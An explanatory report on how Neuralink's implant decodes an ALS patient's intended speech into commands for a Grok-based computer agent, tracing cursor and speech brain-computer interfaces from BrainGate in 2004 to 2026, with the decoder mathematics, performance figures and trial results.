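# How Neuralink's brain implant passes tasks to the Grok agent

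## Background: the implant, the decoder and the agent

On 29 October 2026 Neuralink, a company that makes brain implants, published a video in which Kenneth Shock, a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), gives his computer a task without using his hands or his voice. In his mind, he says "Hey Neuralink" and then the task. Software turns his brain activity into a written command and sends it to an agent built on Grok, an AI model, which operates the computer by itself. 凤凰网's *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (2026) describes a clip in which the agent took over the screen and opened YouTube. Neuralink treats this as an experimental prototype and has shown it with one person.

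A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into commands for a device. Researchers have worked on BCIs for decades, mostly to help paralysed people communicate or use a computer. The agent is the new part here, and understanding its role requires knowing what the disease leaves intact, what the implant records, and how software turns those recordings into words.

### ALS and the motor cortex

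ALS destroys the nerve cells that drive the muscles. The command for a voluntary movement passes through the motor cortex, a strip of the brain's outer layer that runs across the top of the head roughly from ear to ear. Neurons there send long fibres to the brainstem and spinal cord, where a second set of neurons carries the command to the muscles. ALS kills cells in both sets, and muscles that lose their nerve supply weaken and waste away. When the disease affects the tongue, lips, jaw and larynx, speech becomes slurred and may then be lost completely.

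It usually leaves the rest of the mind alone. Antipov (2026), in *Grok начал получать команды от мозга. Neuralink показала экспериментальный интерфейс будущего*, put the point that matters for a BCI: a person with ALS can lose movement and speech and still be able to form thoughts. Sensation mostly survives, and control of the eyes often lasts until late in the disease. (Thinking is not always safe. A minority of people with ALS develop a form of dementia.)

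*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, a June 2026 paper, describes a single participant, T15, who was 45 when he joined a trial in 2023. He could still move his eyes and, a little, his neck. He communicated at 6.8 words a minute through people practised at interpreting his speech, and at 6.3 by typing letter by letter with a head-controlled mouse. Ordinary conversation runs at about 150 words a minute.

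An implant can still record movement signals in a paralysed person because activity in the motor cortex comes before a movement and does not depend on the muscle responding. When someone tries to move a paralysed hand, neurons there still fire, in patterns that vary with the intended movement. Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, has a spinal cord injury, which does not damage the motor cortex because the break lies far below it. The cells that ALS kills include the motor cortex's own output neurons, so the signal may fade as the disease advances. Enough signal survives in two men with ALS, T15 and Shock, for decoders to work, but their results do not show how long it will last in other patients.

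### The N1 implant

Neuralink's N1 is about the size of a quarter, according to Fortune (2024), and sits in a round hole in the skull. Its electrodes are spread along threads thinner than a human hair. The original layout, given in the review *Implanted cortical neuroprosthetics for speech and movement restoration*, has 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads, or 16 per thread. According to Smith, a writer for a technology site, Neuralink has since changed this to 128 thinner threads with eight electrodes each, which keeps the total the same. The electrodes lie about four millimetres deep, according to eWeek's *Neuralink’s Brain Chip Is Now Being Tested on Paralysis Patients*.

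Vance reports in *The Merge* that on 28 January 2024 a surgeon removed a circle of bone from Arbaugh's skull and Neuralink's robot stitched the implant's threads into his motor cortex. *An Integrated Brain-Machine Interface Platform With Thousands of Channels* (Musk, 2019), the company's white paper, explains why a robot is needed. Stiff electrodes provoke an immune response in the soft tissue around them, so Neuralink wanted flexible ones, but flexible electrodes bend before they go in. The robot therefore hooks each thread by a tiny loop at its tip, carries it in on a needle, and withdraws the needle, avoiding the blood vessels on the brain's surface. The paper describes a wired prototype in rats, so it is a guide only to the principles of the N1 implant.

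The threads' exact location matters because different areas of the motor cortex control different parts of the body. The hand and arm area is a natural choice for moving a cursor, while neurons that control the mouth and throat are useful for speech. Particle's *Neuralink Shows Brain Implant Turning Thought Into Spoken Words for ALS Patient*, a news aggregator's summary, gives only "speech-related brain areas" as the location of the activity that Shock's system reads.

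An electrode picks up voltage. When a neuron fires, it produces an electrical pulse, or spike, lasting about a thousandth of a second, and an electrode can detect it if it is very close. The robot places the threads within microns of the target neurons, according to *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial* from UCLH, the London hospital trust that runs the British study of the N1. The 2019 electronics had to amplify voltages below ten millionths of a volt, and then measured each channel 19,300 times a second.

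Software then discards most of that, keeping only a count of spikes, which it detects as moments when the voltage crosses a threshold. *How different immersive environments affect intracortical brain computer interfaces*, a study of two men with spinal cord injuries and a different make of implant, describes a typical method, which sets the threshold at 4.25 times the channel's usual signal level and counts crossings in 20-millisecond windows. Musk reports that a lenient threshold worked better than a strict one, even though it let through about one false spike every five seconds. This makes sense because a decoder that pools hundreds of channels can tolerate some noise but cannot recover a real spike that the threshold excluded.

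An N1 can record from at most about a thousand electrodes, and one person's implant may record from far fewer. In the rat experiments, only about 45% of channels picked up spikes on average, with 70% the best result, and several neighbouring channels often picked up the same neuron. In people, threads can also slip out of the brain. Many of Arbaugh's did in the weeks after surgery, and Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient* put the loss at around 870 of his 1,024 electrodes.

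The N1 has no cable through the skin. It runs on a rechargeable battery and sends its data by radio to an outside device. Basenor's *Neuralink Trial Participant Audrey Crews Creates Art With Her Mind*, a vendor's blog, identifies this device as a computer or tablet paired over Bluetooth. If that is right, the implant must do part of the processing itself, because 1,024 channels at the 2019 sampling rate and ten bits a sample produce almost 200 million bits a second, and Bluetooth carries two or three million. Spike counts fit easily, because one count per electrode every 20 milliseconds comes to about 51,000 small whole numbers a second. Neuralink's app does the heavier work outside the head, turning the data into commands.

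All of this remains experimental. UCLH describes both the implant and the robot as investigational devices, which regulators have allowed for research. Shock received his implant in Neuralink's VOICE, an early feasibility study of speech restoration. According to its registry entry, the study will include six adults with ALS, stroke, spinal cord injury or a related condition who have both severely impaired speech and impaired use of the arms. All participants know they are getting the implant, and there is no comparison group. A study of this design can show that something is possible and reveal early safety problems, but it provides little evidence of how well the device would work across patients in general.

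### What a decoder does

A decoder is software that turns recorded neural activity into cursor movement, speech sounds or words. Engineers get its rules from examples because nobody knows them in advance. The implant's threads land beside different neurons in every person, so there is no standard table that matches each electrode to a movement or speech sound.

Training starts with the person attempting things the engineers already know. A target appears on a screen and the participant tries to move towards it, or a sentence appears and the participant tries to say it. The implant records throughout, and the software stores each stretch of activity together with the instruction on the screen at the time. From many such pairs an algorithm fits a model that predicts the instruction from the activity. In the simplest version for a cursor, the model is a weighted sum:

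v = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄x₁₀₂₄ + b

Here v is the cursor's horizontal speed, each x is the latest spike count from one electrode, and training finds the weights w and the constant b. The usual method picks the values that minimize the squared difference between predicted and intended speed over all the examples. An electrode whose neuron fires more when the person tries to move right gets a positive weight, and one whose signal doesn't help predict the speed gets a weight near zero. A second sum of the same form gives the vertical speed. Speech needs a more elaborate model, generally a neural network, that outputs a probability for each of the forty or so phonemes (the distinct sounds) of English, but it also learns from labelled attempts.

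The labels are the weak point of the method because they record the instruction on the screen, and a participant who was late, distracted or tired may not have been following it at that moment. Recordings also drift from day to day as threads shift slightly and the electrodes lose some neurons and pick up others, so a decoder that worked one day may need new examples later.

Shock could still speak to some extent, which seems to have helped. In Particle's account, engineers had him say sentences aloud, then mouth them silently, then only imagine them. They presumably started with audible speech partly because a microphone can record exactly when each sound occurred. The finished system picks out phonemes and joins them into words, which a computer can then play in Shock's earlier voice, as ForkLog's *Neuralink Patient Plays World of Warcraft Using Mind Control* also reports. The participant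 adapts too, with the help of a live display of the implant's signals. Antipov describes how he can try different ways of saying a word in his mind and see on the display which gives the clearer response.

The training sequence includes both attempted speech and inner speech, which news reports tend to confuse. Attempted speech means trying to move the muscles of speech, whether or not they respond. Inner speech means saying words in the mind without trying to move those muscles. The two can look identical to an onlooker when a person's face no longer moves. Antipov's careful report still mixes them, saying in one paragraph that the participant mentally pronounces the wake phrase and in another that the system uses signals from attempts to speak. The difference matters for privacy because people attempt speech when they want someone to hear it, while inner speech goes on all day.

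In both kinds of decoding, as Antipov says, the software learns to recognise particular intentions to do with speech or controlling a device, and it does not read thoughts freely. The electrodes sample only a few small patches of cortex that deal with movement, so a memory or opinion that the person is not putting into words or an attempted action has no obvious route into the recording. A decoder can also produce only the kind of output it was built to give, which is phonemes for a speech decoder and speed for a cursor decoder. Either may still produce an output from unrelated activity, but that output will be an error and won't reveal what the person was thinking. Words said silently to oneself are the harder case, because they can leave traces in the same areas.

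Academic laboratories were translating brain activity into speech before Neuralink was. After an earlier video of Shock had drawn millions of views, זרחין (2026) pointed out in *השבב של מאסק החזיר לחולה ALS את הקול* that laboratories had been doing this for years, and that one patient in California had been using the technology at home for more than two years.

### The agent, and who owns what

A computer-use agent is an AI model that takes a task in ordinary language and carries it out on a computer through actions such as clicking and typing. It checks the result of each action, chooses the next one, and stops when it judges the task done.

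According to the body of 凤凰网's report on the prototype, the BCI turns what the person means to say into usable input, and the agent takes the task from there. On this description, Grok needs no access to the neurons. It receives a request much like a typed one, and any agent that accepts written tasks could in principle replace it. Headlines about the prototype tend to be less accurate about where Grok sits. Гоменюк (2026), in *В нейроинтерфейс Neuralink встроили чат-бот Grok*, describes the chatbot as built into the neural interface, and the title of 凤凰网's report describes it as plugged into the brain.

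The implant and the agent come from separate companies, both headed by Elon Musk. He founded Neuralink in 2016 with a group of scientists and engineers and owns more than half of it. Grok comes from the company that Musk started as xAI, which his rocket company, SpaceX, acquired in February 2026. The business officially became SpaceXAI in July, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. On 4 October, Musk said that it would become SpaceXSI, following President Trump's call to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Chu (2026) in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*. Musk gave no date for the change, and the company had not yet announced a new brand or account when 华尔街见闻 covered his remarks in *马斯克跟AI分手！SpaceXAI又改名了*. 凤凰网 was using the name SpaceXSI on 30 October. All three names refer to the AI arm of SpaceX,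 which does not include Neuralink.

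## Moving a cursor by implant, 2004 to 2026

People were moving cursors with brain implants two decades before Neuralink connected an AI agent to one. In June 2004, surgeons at Rhode Island Hospital implanted the first sensor of the BrainGate system in Matthew Nagle, a Massachusetts man paralysed from the neck down since 2001, according to Rehab Management.

In *Neuronal ensemble control of prosthetic devices by a human with tetraplegia*, Hochberg, Serruya and colleagues (2006) found that Nagle's motor cortex still responded when he meant to move his hand, three years after his injury, which nobody could be sure of beforehand. With a cursor driven by those neurons, he opened simulated e-mail, played Pong and adjusted the volume of a television, according to Brown University's *Controlling Movement Through Thought Alone* (2006). He could hold a conversation while using the cursor.

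His control was rough, though. The review *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation* reports that he reached 73–95% of targets, taking 2.5 seconds on average. His sensor was a silicon square four millimetres wide with 96 working electrodes, according to the same review.

The electrodes changed little over the next decade, but the decoders improved a good deal. Pandarinath, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2017), in *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface*, tested a later BrainGate system with three people, who copied sentences by pointing and clicking at an on-screen keyboard without word prediction. T5, a man with a spinal cord injury, typed 39.2 correct characters a minute; T6, a woman with ALS, typed 31.6; and T7, a man with ALS, typed 13.5. The best earlier study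 of the same kind had reached 9.4. T5's rate is about eight words a minute, compared with 12 to 19 for people without a disability typing on a smartphone, but it may be enough for many users. In a survey that Pandarinath and colleagues cite, 59% of people with ALS said they would be satisfied with 10 to 14 characters a minute.

### The control loop

A cursor BCI repeats a short cycle. In the 2017 system, the software first counted threshold crossings on each electrode in 15-millisecond bins. For T6, it also measured the strength of the high-frequency signal. A decoder then estimated the speed and direction the person intended.

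A plain weighted sum of the counts would give a velocity, but a jittery one, because a single electrode may catch one spike or none in so short a time. Pandarinath and colleagues used a Kalman filter, which also takes the cursor's recent motion into account. In its general form the calculation is:

vₜ = A vₜ₋₁ + K (xₜ − C A vₜ₋₁)

vₜ is the new velocity estimate, vₜ₋₁ is the previous one and xₜ is the list of new spike counts. A describes how much of the last velocity normally carries over to the next instant, so A vₜ₋₁ predicts the new velocity before the new brain activity is taken into account. C converts that prediction into the spike counts that would usually accompany it. The term in brackets is the difference between the actual and predicted counts, and K sets how strongly that difference changes the estimate. The difference stays near zero while the person keeps going in the same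 direction, so the cursor continues smoothly. When the person changes direction, the counts stop matching the prediction and the estimate shifts towards the new direction over the next few bins.

The computer then moves the cursor. At 400 pixels a second, each 15-millisecond estimate moves it six pixels. If the person sees the cursor veering left, they aim further right, and the next count includes the changed brain activity.

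This last step makes a noisy decoder usable. A bad estimate moves the cursor by a few pixels, and the person can steer against an error that persists. Correcting the cursor this way works only if the screen shows its current position, because someone who reacts to an old position will overshoot, so the researchers used a monitor that refreshed 120 times a second.

In training, T5 and T7 first watched a cursor that moved by itself and tried to move along with it, which gave the software enough labelled examples to build a first decoder. They then steered with that decoder while the software collected a second set of examples and refitted it. The refit assumes that the person was aiming straight at the target the whole time, even when the cursor went elsewhere, so the software can use the first decoder's mistakes to correct it.

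The movements that people attempt don't have to resemble using a mouse. T5 imagined moving his whole arm. T6's decoder used movements of her thumb and index finger, but once she was in control, she said, "It feels like my right hand has become a joystick." Leigh Hochberg, who led the 2006 study, told Scientific American in *What It's like to Live with a Brain Chip* that he knows a system is on the right track when participants can't say exactly how they did something.

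### How a click is decoded

Decoding velocity lets a user move the cursor onto a button but not press it. The simplest solution is dwelling, in which the system selects whatever the cursor has rested on for a set time. T5 and T6 had to hold the cursor still for one second. T7, who had no other way to select, had to keep it on the target for a total of 1.5 seconds. Dwelling is slow, and the system may select something when the user has only paused to think.

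T5 and T6 could also click by attempting to squeeze their left hand. Their implants were in the left side of the brain, which mainly controls the right side of the body, and they steered the cursor with movements of the right arm or hand. The left-hand squeeze still produced a pattern that the software could tell apart from steering.

A second decoder, a hidden Markov model, detected that pattern. The model had two states, moving and clicking, and every 15 milliseconds it calculated the probability that the person was in each. It combined how closely the current activity resembled activity recorded during earlier clicks with how likely a person was to switch from one state to the other. When the probability of a click stayed above a threshold for two bins in a row, or 30 milliseconds, the computer clicked.

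The threshold has to be high enough to avoid unintended clicks but low enough that the user doesn't have to squeeze repeatedly. Pandarinath and colleagues set it so that 93% of the probabilities in the calibration data fell below it. With that threshold, 92.6% of T6's clicks and 97.7% of T5's landed on the correct target. Most of the wrong clicks fell just outside the target's edge, which suggests that pointing errors caused more of them than click errors did.

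Neuralink extends the idea by assigning different intended movements to left, right and middle clicks. Games need even more commands. *Neuralink trial participant ditches mouth stick to play GTA 6* (Morales, 2026) describes a participant who works a PlayStation 5 controller with imagined taps of the ring finger and slides of the hand.

### Why decoders need recalibrating

A decoder fitted in the morning may push the cursor to one side by the afternoon. Suppose an electrode has a weight of 20 in the decoder, so that each spike in a bin adds 20 pixels a second to the cursor's rightward speed. If its neuron starts firing one extra spike per bin for a reason unrelated to movement, the cursor will slide right at 20 pixels a second even when the user tries to hold it still. T7 had this problem within tens of minutes. The researchers measured his resting activity for 30 seconds before each block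 of tests, and the software kept a running estimate of the unwanted velocity and subtracted it.

Correcting a constant pull does not fix the slower drift from day to day, so the user has to follow targets again while the software refits the decoder. Pandarinath and colleagues wanted to measure the system's peak performance, so they recalibrated before every set of measurements. Their scores show how well it worked when freshly tuned, but give little indication of how well it would work at the end of a long day.

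Neuralink's participants spent about 55 minutes a week on calibration, mostly in daily sessions of around ten minutes, according to *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (Łysoń, 2026). In October 2026 the company described a way to reduce this time by training models on more than 50,000 hours of recordings of participants' brain activity, most of them without labels showing what the person had been trying to do. The models learned recurring patterns in this activity and passed the decoder a steadier version of the signal. Some participants could then calibrate for ten minutes a week instead of ten minutes a day. Some decoders stayed accurate for more than three weeks, and in one experiment a participant used a decoder calibrated about 20 months earlier.

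Each new user still has to start with some calibration. Academic researchers have had some success pooling data. *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* (2025) describes a model trained on 2,000 hours of recordings from more than 30 monkeys and humans, which improved decoding on eight tasks. Neuralink also wants a shared model, but Łysoń reports that the company's pooled models had not improved live control by October.

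### Bits per second

Typing speed depends on the keyboard layout and the sentence as well as the implant. To measure the control itself, researchers use a grid of identical squares. One square lights up, the user selects it, and another lights up at once. The score is the achieved bitrate:

B = log₂(N − 1) × max(S − 2E, 0) / t

B is the score in bits per second, N is the number of squares, S is the number of selections, E is the number of wrong selections and t is the time in seconds. The logarithm gives the information in one choice. For example, picking one of 32 equally likely options conveys five bits. Using N − 1 leaves one square out of the count, as if it were a delete key. Each error subtracts two selections from the total, one because it was wrong and another for the correction it would require on a real keyboard. The max stops the score from falling below zero.

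On a 6 × 6 grid, N is 36 and log₂ 35 is about 5.13. If a user makes 90 selections in two minutes and three are wrong, S − 2E is 84, or 0.7 per second. Multiplying 0.7 by 5.13 gives about 3.6 bits per second. T5 averaged 3.7 bits per second on a grid of this size. T6 averaged 2.2 and T7 averaged 1.4.

The size of the grid affects the score. When T5 moved to a 9 × 9 grid, his score rose to 4.16 bits per second, even though his rate of correct selections, after subtracting errors, fell from about 0.72 to 0.66 a second. Each selection carried more bits because there were more squares to choose from. Neuralink's public version of the task, Webgrid, has a 30 × 30 grid, according to *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, an explainer on the fan site ElonX. A correct choice there carries about 9.8 bits. Ordinary software rarely offers 900 equally likely options, and someone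 choosing between "OK" and "Cancel" conveys one bit at most. The measure is useful for comparing control on the same grid, but it exaggerates how much a person can tell a computer in everyday use.

### Noland Arbaugh and the retracted threads

Arbaugh had been paralysed from the neck down for eight years before his operation in January 2024. The following month, Musk announced that the patient could move a mouse around the screen "by just thinking", Fortune reported. In May, Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024), named after the trial Arbaugh had joined, gave figures for his performance. He scored 4.6 bits per second on the grid task in his first research session, just above T5's best average, and later reached 8.0. Neuralink's engineers scored about 10 with a mouse.

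If Arbaugh was playing on a 30 × 30 grid, 8.0 bits per second is about 49 correct selections a minute after subtracting errors. T5's 3.7 bits per second on the coarse grid is about 43. Most of Arbaugh's advantage would then be in precision, since each of his squares took up a twenty-fifth as much of the grid as each of T5's.

Between those two scores, he nearly lost the use of the implant. After most of its threads came out of his brain, his daily best score fell to around 2. He asked whether the implant could be removed, repaired or replaced. Neuralink's medical team preferred to avoid a second brain operation and gather more information first, according to Popular Science.

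The company changed the software instead. It made the recording algorithm more sensitive to the combined activity of groups of neurons, which an electrode can pick up without isolating any one cell. It also improved the decoder and the user interface. His scores returned to about 8 and stayed there. Musk estimated that only 10–15% of the electrodes were still working (Popular Science, *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*). These were enough, probably because steering a cursor takes only two velocities and a click. A speech decoder has to distinguish dozens of sounds, so it might not work after a similar loss.

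For the second participant, Alex, surgeons reduced the brain's motion during the operation and left a smaller gap between the implant and the brain's surface. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* on his case reports no thread retraction. But the second Popular Science article reports that 39% of his electrodes worked, so many electrodes may record nothing useful even when their threads stay in place.

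Nobody has had the threads for three years yet, so it is unknown how long they will last. Stiff electrode arrays of the kind BrainGate uses have a much longer record. *Performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in people with implanted brain–computer interfaces* (Hahn et al., 2026) reports that most of the arrays in 14 people kept yielding decodable movement signals, for up to 7.3 years.

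### Scores since 2024

New participants now learn quickly. Alex moved a cursor within five minutes of first connecting his implant to a computer. Paul, a British participant with motor neurone disease (a group of diseases, the most common of which is ALS), had surgery in October 2025 and began using a cursor the next day, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant*. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that by January 2026 a participant called Nick had passed 10 bits per second within his first week. It puts ordinary mouse users at 8 to 10 bits per second.

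The newest published score is 11.32 bits per second. Neuralink announced it at the start of October 2026 along with its work on calibration, and credited it to a participant it calls P15. The company's previous record was 10.39, and three participants beat it. Neuralink says most people without a movement impairment score lower than 11.32. That may be true of people trying the task casually, but practised players do much better. ElonX gives the best score at Neuralink as 17.1, on a 35 × 35 grid and presumably with an ordinary mouse. Antipov (2026), in *Рекорд мозга*, warns against comparing scores directly with those from other laboratories because they use different tasks and ways of counting.

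Neuralink showed a second method of control in the same announcement. The software tries to work out which object the user wants and jumps the cursor to it, instead of decoding a path across the screen. Łysoń calls this a "teleporting" cursor and sees it as a move away from copying the hand and mouse. The method also gives up some of the protection of the control loop, because a user can correct a drifting cursor on its way to the target but can notice a wrong jump only after it has happened.

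### What people do with it

Before the implant, Arbaugh worked a tablet with a stylus held in his mouth. A caregiver had to put it in place, he could use it only while sitting upright, and he couldn't speak normally with it in. Long sessions tired his muscles and could cause pressure sores. With the implant he could lie in bed and browse the web, play chess and Civilization VI with friends, and stream his games. Still, Arbaugh told Neuralink that he had thought the mouth stick "a lot better than BCI" only a month before he changed his mind.

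Alex, a former automotive technician, used computer-aided design software on his second day with the implant and designed a mount for its charger, which he had 3D printed. He relies on an on-screen switch to choose whether his cursor movements zoom, pan or drag, because the implant gives him fewer distinct commands than a hand on a mouse would. For shooting games, he combines the implant with a mouth-operated joystick so he can aim and move at the same time.

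Cursor control was already good enough for ordinary software before Neuralink's first human implant. In *Cortical control of a tablet computer by people with paralysis*, three BrainGate participants operated an unmodified tablet, which received their decoded movements as if from a Bluetooth mouse. They browsed, sent messages and played a piano app, and two of them chatted with each other. T15, the man with ALS described earlier, has come closest to everyday use. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* reports that over nearly two years he used his BCI at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present and kept a full-time job. He used the cursor in place of a mouse and decoded speech in place of a keyboard.

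Neuralink's participants also used their implants for long hours. Arbaugh once used his for 69 hours in a week, 35 in research sessions and 34 for himself. A year after his surgery, the first three participants averaged 6.5 hours of independent use a day, according to The Debrief. By September 2025, twelve people had logged more than 15,000 hours over 2,000 days (Stocktwits, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Expands Human Trials As 12 Patients Clock 15,000 Hours*), or about seven and a half hours a day. These people volunteered for an experimental operation, so they were probably keener than most to use the implant. A newer Neuralink trial, LINK, should provide better evidence. It will test whether the implant helps people with severe paralysis use computers. *Neuralink ALS Trial Opens to Test Brain Implant Control* (John-Anyaehie, 2026) reported that the trial was open for enrolment at the start of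 December 2026.

Controlling a cursor by implant is still slow or tiring in some ways. Typing one letter at a time is the clearest case, and in May 2024 Neuralink still listed text entry as a feature it had to add. Calibration takes time that users would rather spend on something else. T7 asked for the cursor to return to the centre after each selection so he could concentrate on one movement at a time. T6, who could still move her fingers, found it hard to imagine moving them while keeping them still, although she scored about the same when she kept them still.

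To play a video with any of these systems, a person has to find the browser, open it, select the search box, enter the words and pick a result. The user makes at least one movement and a click for each step, and checks each one as it happens, because the cursor is always visible and the next movement depends on its position. A decoding error therefore tends to move the cursor a few pixels off or cause one wrong click, and the user is already looking at the place where it went wrong. Handing the whole task to an agent removes most of that effort and checking.

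## Turning intended speech into text, 2021 to 2026

In November 2025 a reporter watched Brad Smith, a Neuralink participant with ALS, answer a question by steering a cursor around an on-screen keyboard. According to The Verge's *Did Neuralink make the wrong bet?*, his 16-word reply took one minute and 17 seconds, which is about 12 words a minute. Better cursor control would make him only somewhat faster, because he would still have to pick out the words piece by piece.

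Speech decoding removes the need for a keyboard. The user tries to say a sentence, and software works out the words from the brain's commands to the muscles, the same kind of signal used to control a cursor. A researcher quoted in Popular Science's *Brain implant helps woman with paralysis speak with her own voice again* says this signal comes after the person has decided what to say, which words to use and how to move the vocal tract.

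### From 50 words to 125,000

Researchers score these systems by word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the system replaced with a different word, D the number it dropped, I the number it inserted and N the number the person intended. If someone means "please open my mail" and the screen shows "please open bail", the system has dropped "my" and replaced "mail" with "bail", so the rate is 2/4, or 50%.

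In 2021 David Moses and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), reported on a man who had lost intelligible speech after a brainstem stroke and had a sheet of 128 electrodes on the surface of his brain. As he tried to say words from a list of 50, the system produced sentences at about 15 words a minute, with a word error rate of about 26%. Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts* describes this as the first brain-to-speech decoder to work in a person with speech paralysis.

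Software can learn each word in a list of 50 as a separate pattern from repeated attempts, but nobody could do enough repetitions to cover a whole dictionary. The later systems instead decode phonemes, the sounds that make up words. A pronouncing dictionary lists the phonemes in each word, so a user can produce a word that never came up in training.

A Stanford team led by Francis Willett used this approach in 2023 with a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly because of ALS. She had four small silicon arrays in her cortex, each with 64 electrodes. The system decoded her attempted speech at 62 words a minute, more than three times the previous record for a communication BCI. Its word error rate was 9.1% with a 50-word vocabulary and 23.8% with a 125,000-word vocabulary. A larger vocabulary contains more words that sound alike, so an error rate is hard to interpret without the vocabulary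 size.

UCSF reported a faster result the same year. Huxiu's *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site, says that a woman severely paralysed by a stroke reached 78 words a minute. An on-screen avatar spoke the words for her. Scientific American puts the error rate of both 2023 systems at around 25%, which it says limits their usefulness. At a word error rate of 23.8%, only about 7% of ten-word sentences would be free of mistakes, assuming errors are independent.

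In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, cut the error rate to about a tenth of that. Their participant was Casey Harrell, the man with ALS called T15 in the research papers, who has 256 electrodes in his speech motor cortex. Brown University's *Brain-computer interface allows man with ALS to 'speak' again* (2024) reports that the system reached 99.6% word accuracy with a 50-word vocabulary within half an hour in the first session. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, it reached 90.2% after another 1.4 hours of training data, and later held at 97.5%. At 97.5% accuracy, roughly 78% of ten-word sentences would be free of errors.

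But at 31.6 words a minute, he was slower than the Stanford participant. The decoder may not have limited his speed, because he later sped up a good deal by changing how he tried to speak.

### How the decoder works

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, the later study of Harrell, describes his decoder in enough detail to trace a sentence through it. Neuralink has not published its design, but published outlines of Shock's system include the same broad stages.

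The software first computes two values for each electrode every 20 milliseconds, the number of threshold crossings, as in a cursor decoder, and the signal's average power in the frequency range where spikes appear. With 256 electrodes, that makes 512 values per interval. The software rescales each value against its recent average so that an overall increase in an electrode's signal strength does not distort the result.

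A neural network then turns these numbers into probabilities. Every 80 milliseconds it outputs 41 of them: one for each of 39 phonemes, one for silence and one for a "blank", which stands for no new sound. At 56 words a minute a word lasts about a second, or 13 outputs, while "mail" has only three phonemes. The software closes the gap by merging repeats and deleting blanks:

M M blank EY EY EY blank L L → M EY L

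EY is the vowel in "mail". A blank between two identical sounds also prevents them from being merged, so "bad day" keeps both Ds.

Training such a network raises a difficulty that a cursor decoder does not have. The researchers know which sentence Harrell was trying to say, because it was on the screen, but not when he attempted each sound. They use a method called connectionist temporal classification, which adds up the probabilities of all the possible timings:

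P(y) = Σ p₁(π₁) × p₂(π₂) × … × p_T(π_T)

Here y is the correct string of phonemes and T is the number of outputs. Each π is a sequence of T symbols that becomes y after the software merges repeats and deletes blanks, and the sum runs over all such sequences. The term p₁(π₁) is the probability the network gave the sequence's first symbol at the first output, and so on. Training adjusts the network to increase P(y). It needs only the sentence as a label, so it also works when the person makes no sound.

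The next job is to find words. Software searches for sentences that fit the phoneme probabilities and scores each candidate with the help of a language model, which estimates how likely a string of words is in English. In its general form the score is:

score(W) = log P_net(W) + α log P_LM(W)

W is the candidate sentence. P_net measures how well the sentence's phonemes fit the network's output, P_LM is the sentence's probability as English, and α sets the language model's weight.

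Harrell's system does this twice. While he speaks, a fast model, which predicts each word from the previous few, puts provisional text on the screen about a fifth of a second behind him. When he stops, the software repeats the search with a larger version of that model, and a large language model re-ranks the best candidates, so the wording can change after he has finished. This last stage takes a median of 1.2 seconds for sentences under 20 words and 5.2 seconds for longer ones.

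If he wants, a speech synthesiser then reads the text aloud. *A Lost Voice Regained* reports that researchers tuned the 2024 system's synthesiser to his voice using recordings from before his illness, including podcasts. The synthesiser works from the finished text, so it repeats any mistakes in it.

### How a language model repairs an error, or makes one

Suppose a user tries to say "open my mail". M and B both begin with closed lips, so attempts at them probably produce similar activity, and the network rates B as slightly more likely. Later the user tries to say "search for Bale", meaning the footballer Gareth Bale, and the network gives B a fairly high probability. The table shows how the software would choose the last word in each case. The numbers are invented, and the two probabilities count equally (α = 1), so multiplying them gives the same ranking as adding their logarithms.

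| Intended phrase | Candidate | Fit to brain activity | Probability as English | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open my mail | mail | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| open my mail | bail | 0.50 | 0.00001 | 0.000005 |
| search for Bale | Bale | 0.70 | 0.0001 | 0.00007 |
| search for Bale | mail | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.0002 |

The language model corrects "open my bail" to "open my mail", because people rarely open their bail. It also changes "search for Bale" to "search for mail", because "mail" is a much more common word, although the brain activity alone would have given the correct result. A larger α gives the language model more weight, so it would produce more corrections like the first and more errors like the second. Only the language model can choose between "mail" and "male", which have the same phonemes and so cannot be distinguished from the brain activity.

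Names, technical terms and unusual requests are therefore most at risk. Harrell's system has a spelling mode for these cases, in which he tries to say the letters one by one.

Errors of this kind can also be hard to spot. Harrell marked the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as only mostly correct, but it is good English, and a reader who did not know what he meant would have little reason to question it. Other sentences are obviously garbled, such as "very decision because you will see so many jokes".

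### Harrell's two years at home

The system that achieved 97.5% in 2024 still needed a researcher to come to Harrell's home and connect it. Regulators then allowed his carers to connect it, starting 281 days after surgery. His average use rose from 3.7 to 9.5 hours a day, and he used the system on 364 of the next 397 days. Setup took about 20 minutes, and the system could then run for up to 19 hours without help.

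Over the whole period he communicated 183,060 sentences (nearly two million words) at an average of 56 words a minute. He began by trying to speak aloud and later switched to moving his face silently, which he found less tiring. His speed rose from about 30 words a minute to more than 50.

The change lowered accuracy somewhat. When he copied sentences from a screen, the decoder got more than 99% of words right at 30.6 words a minute with voiced attempts, and 96.5% at 49.7 words a minute with silent ones. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) identifies Harrell as the participant. The 99% in its headline comes from copying tests, while the 56 words a minute comes from daily life, so the two figures do not describe the same performance.

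The study's figure for daily life is 92%, and it counts something different again. It is the share of sentences that Harrell rated at least mostly correct, including those he had fixed himself:

| Harrell's rating | Share of sentences |
|---|---|
| Correct as decoded | 53.3% |
| Corrected by him | 12.9% |
| Mostly correct | 26.1% |
| Incorrect | 7.7% |

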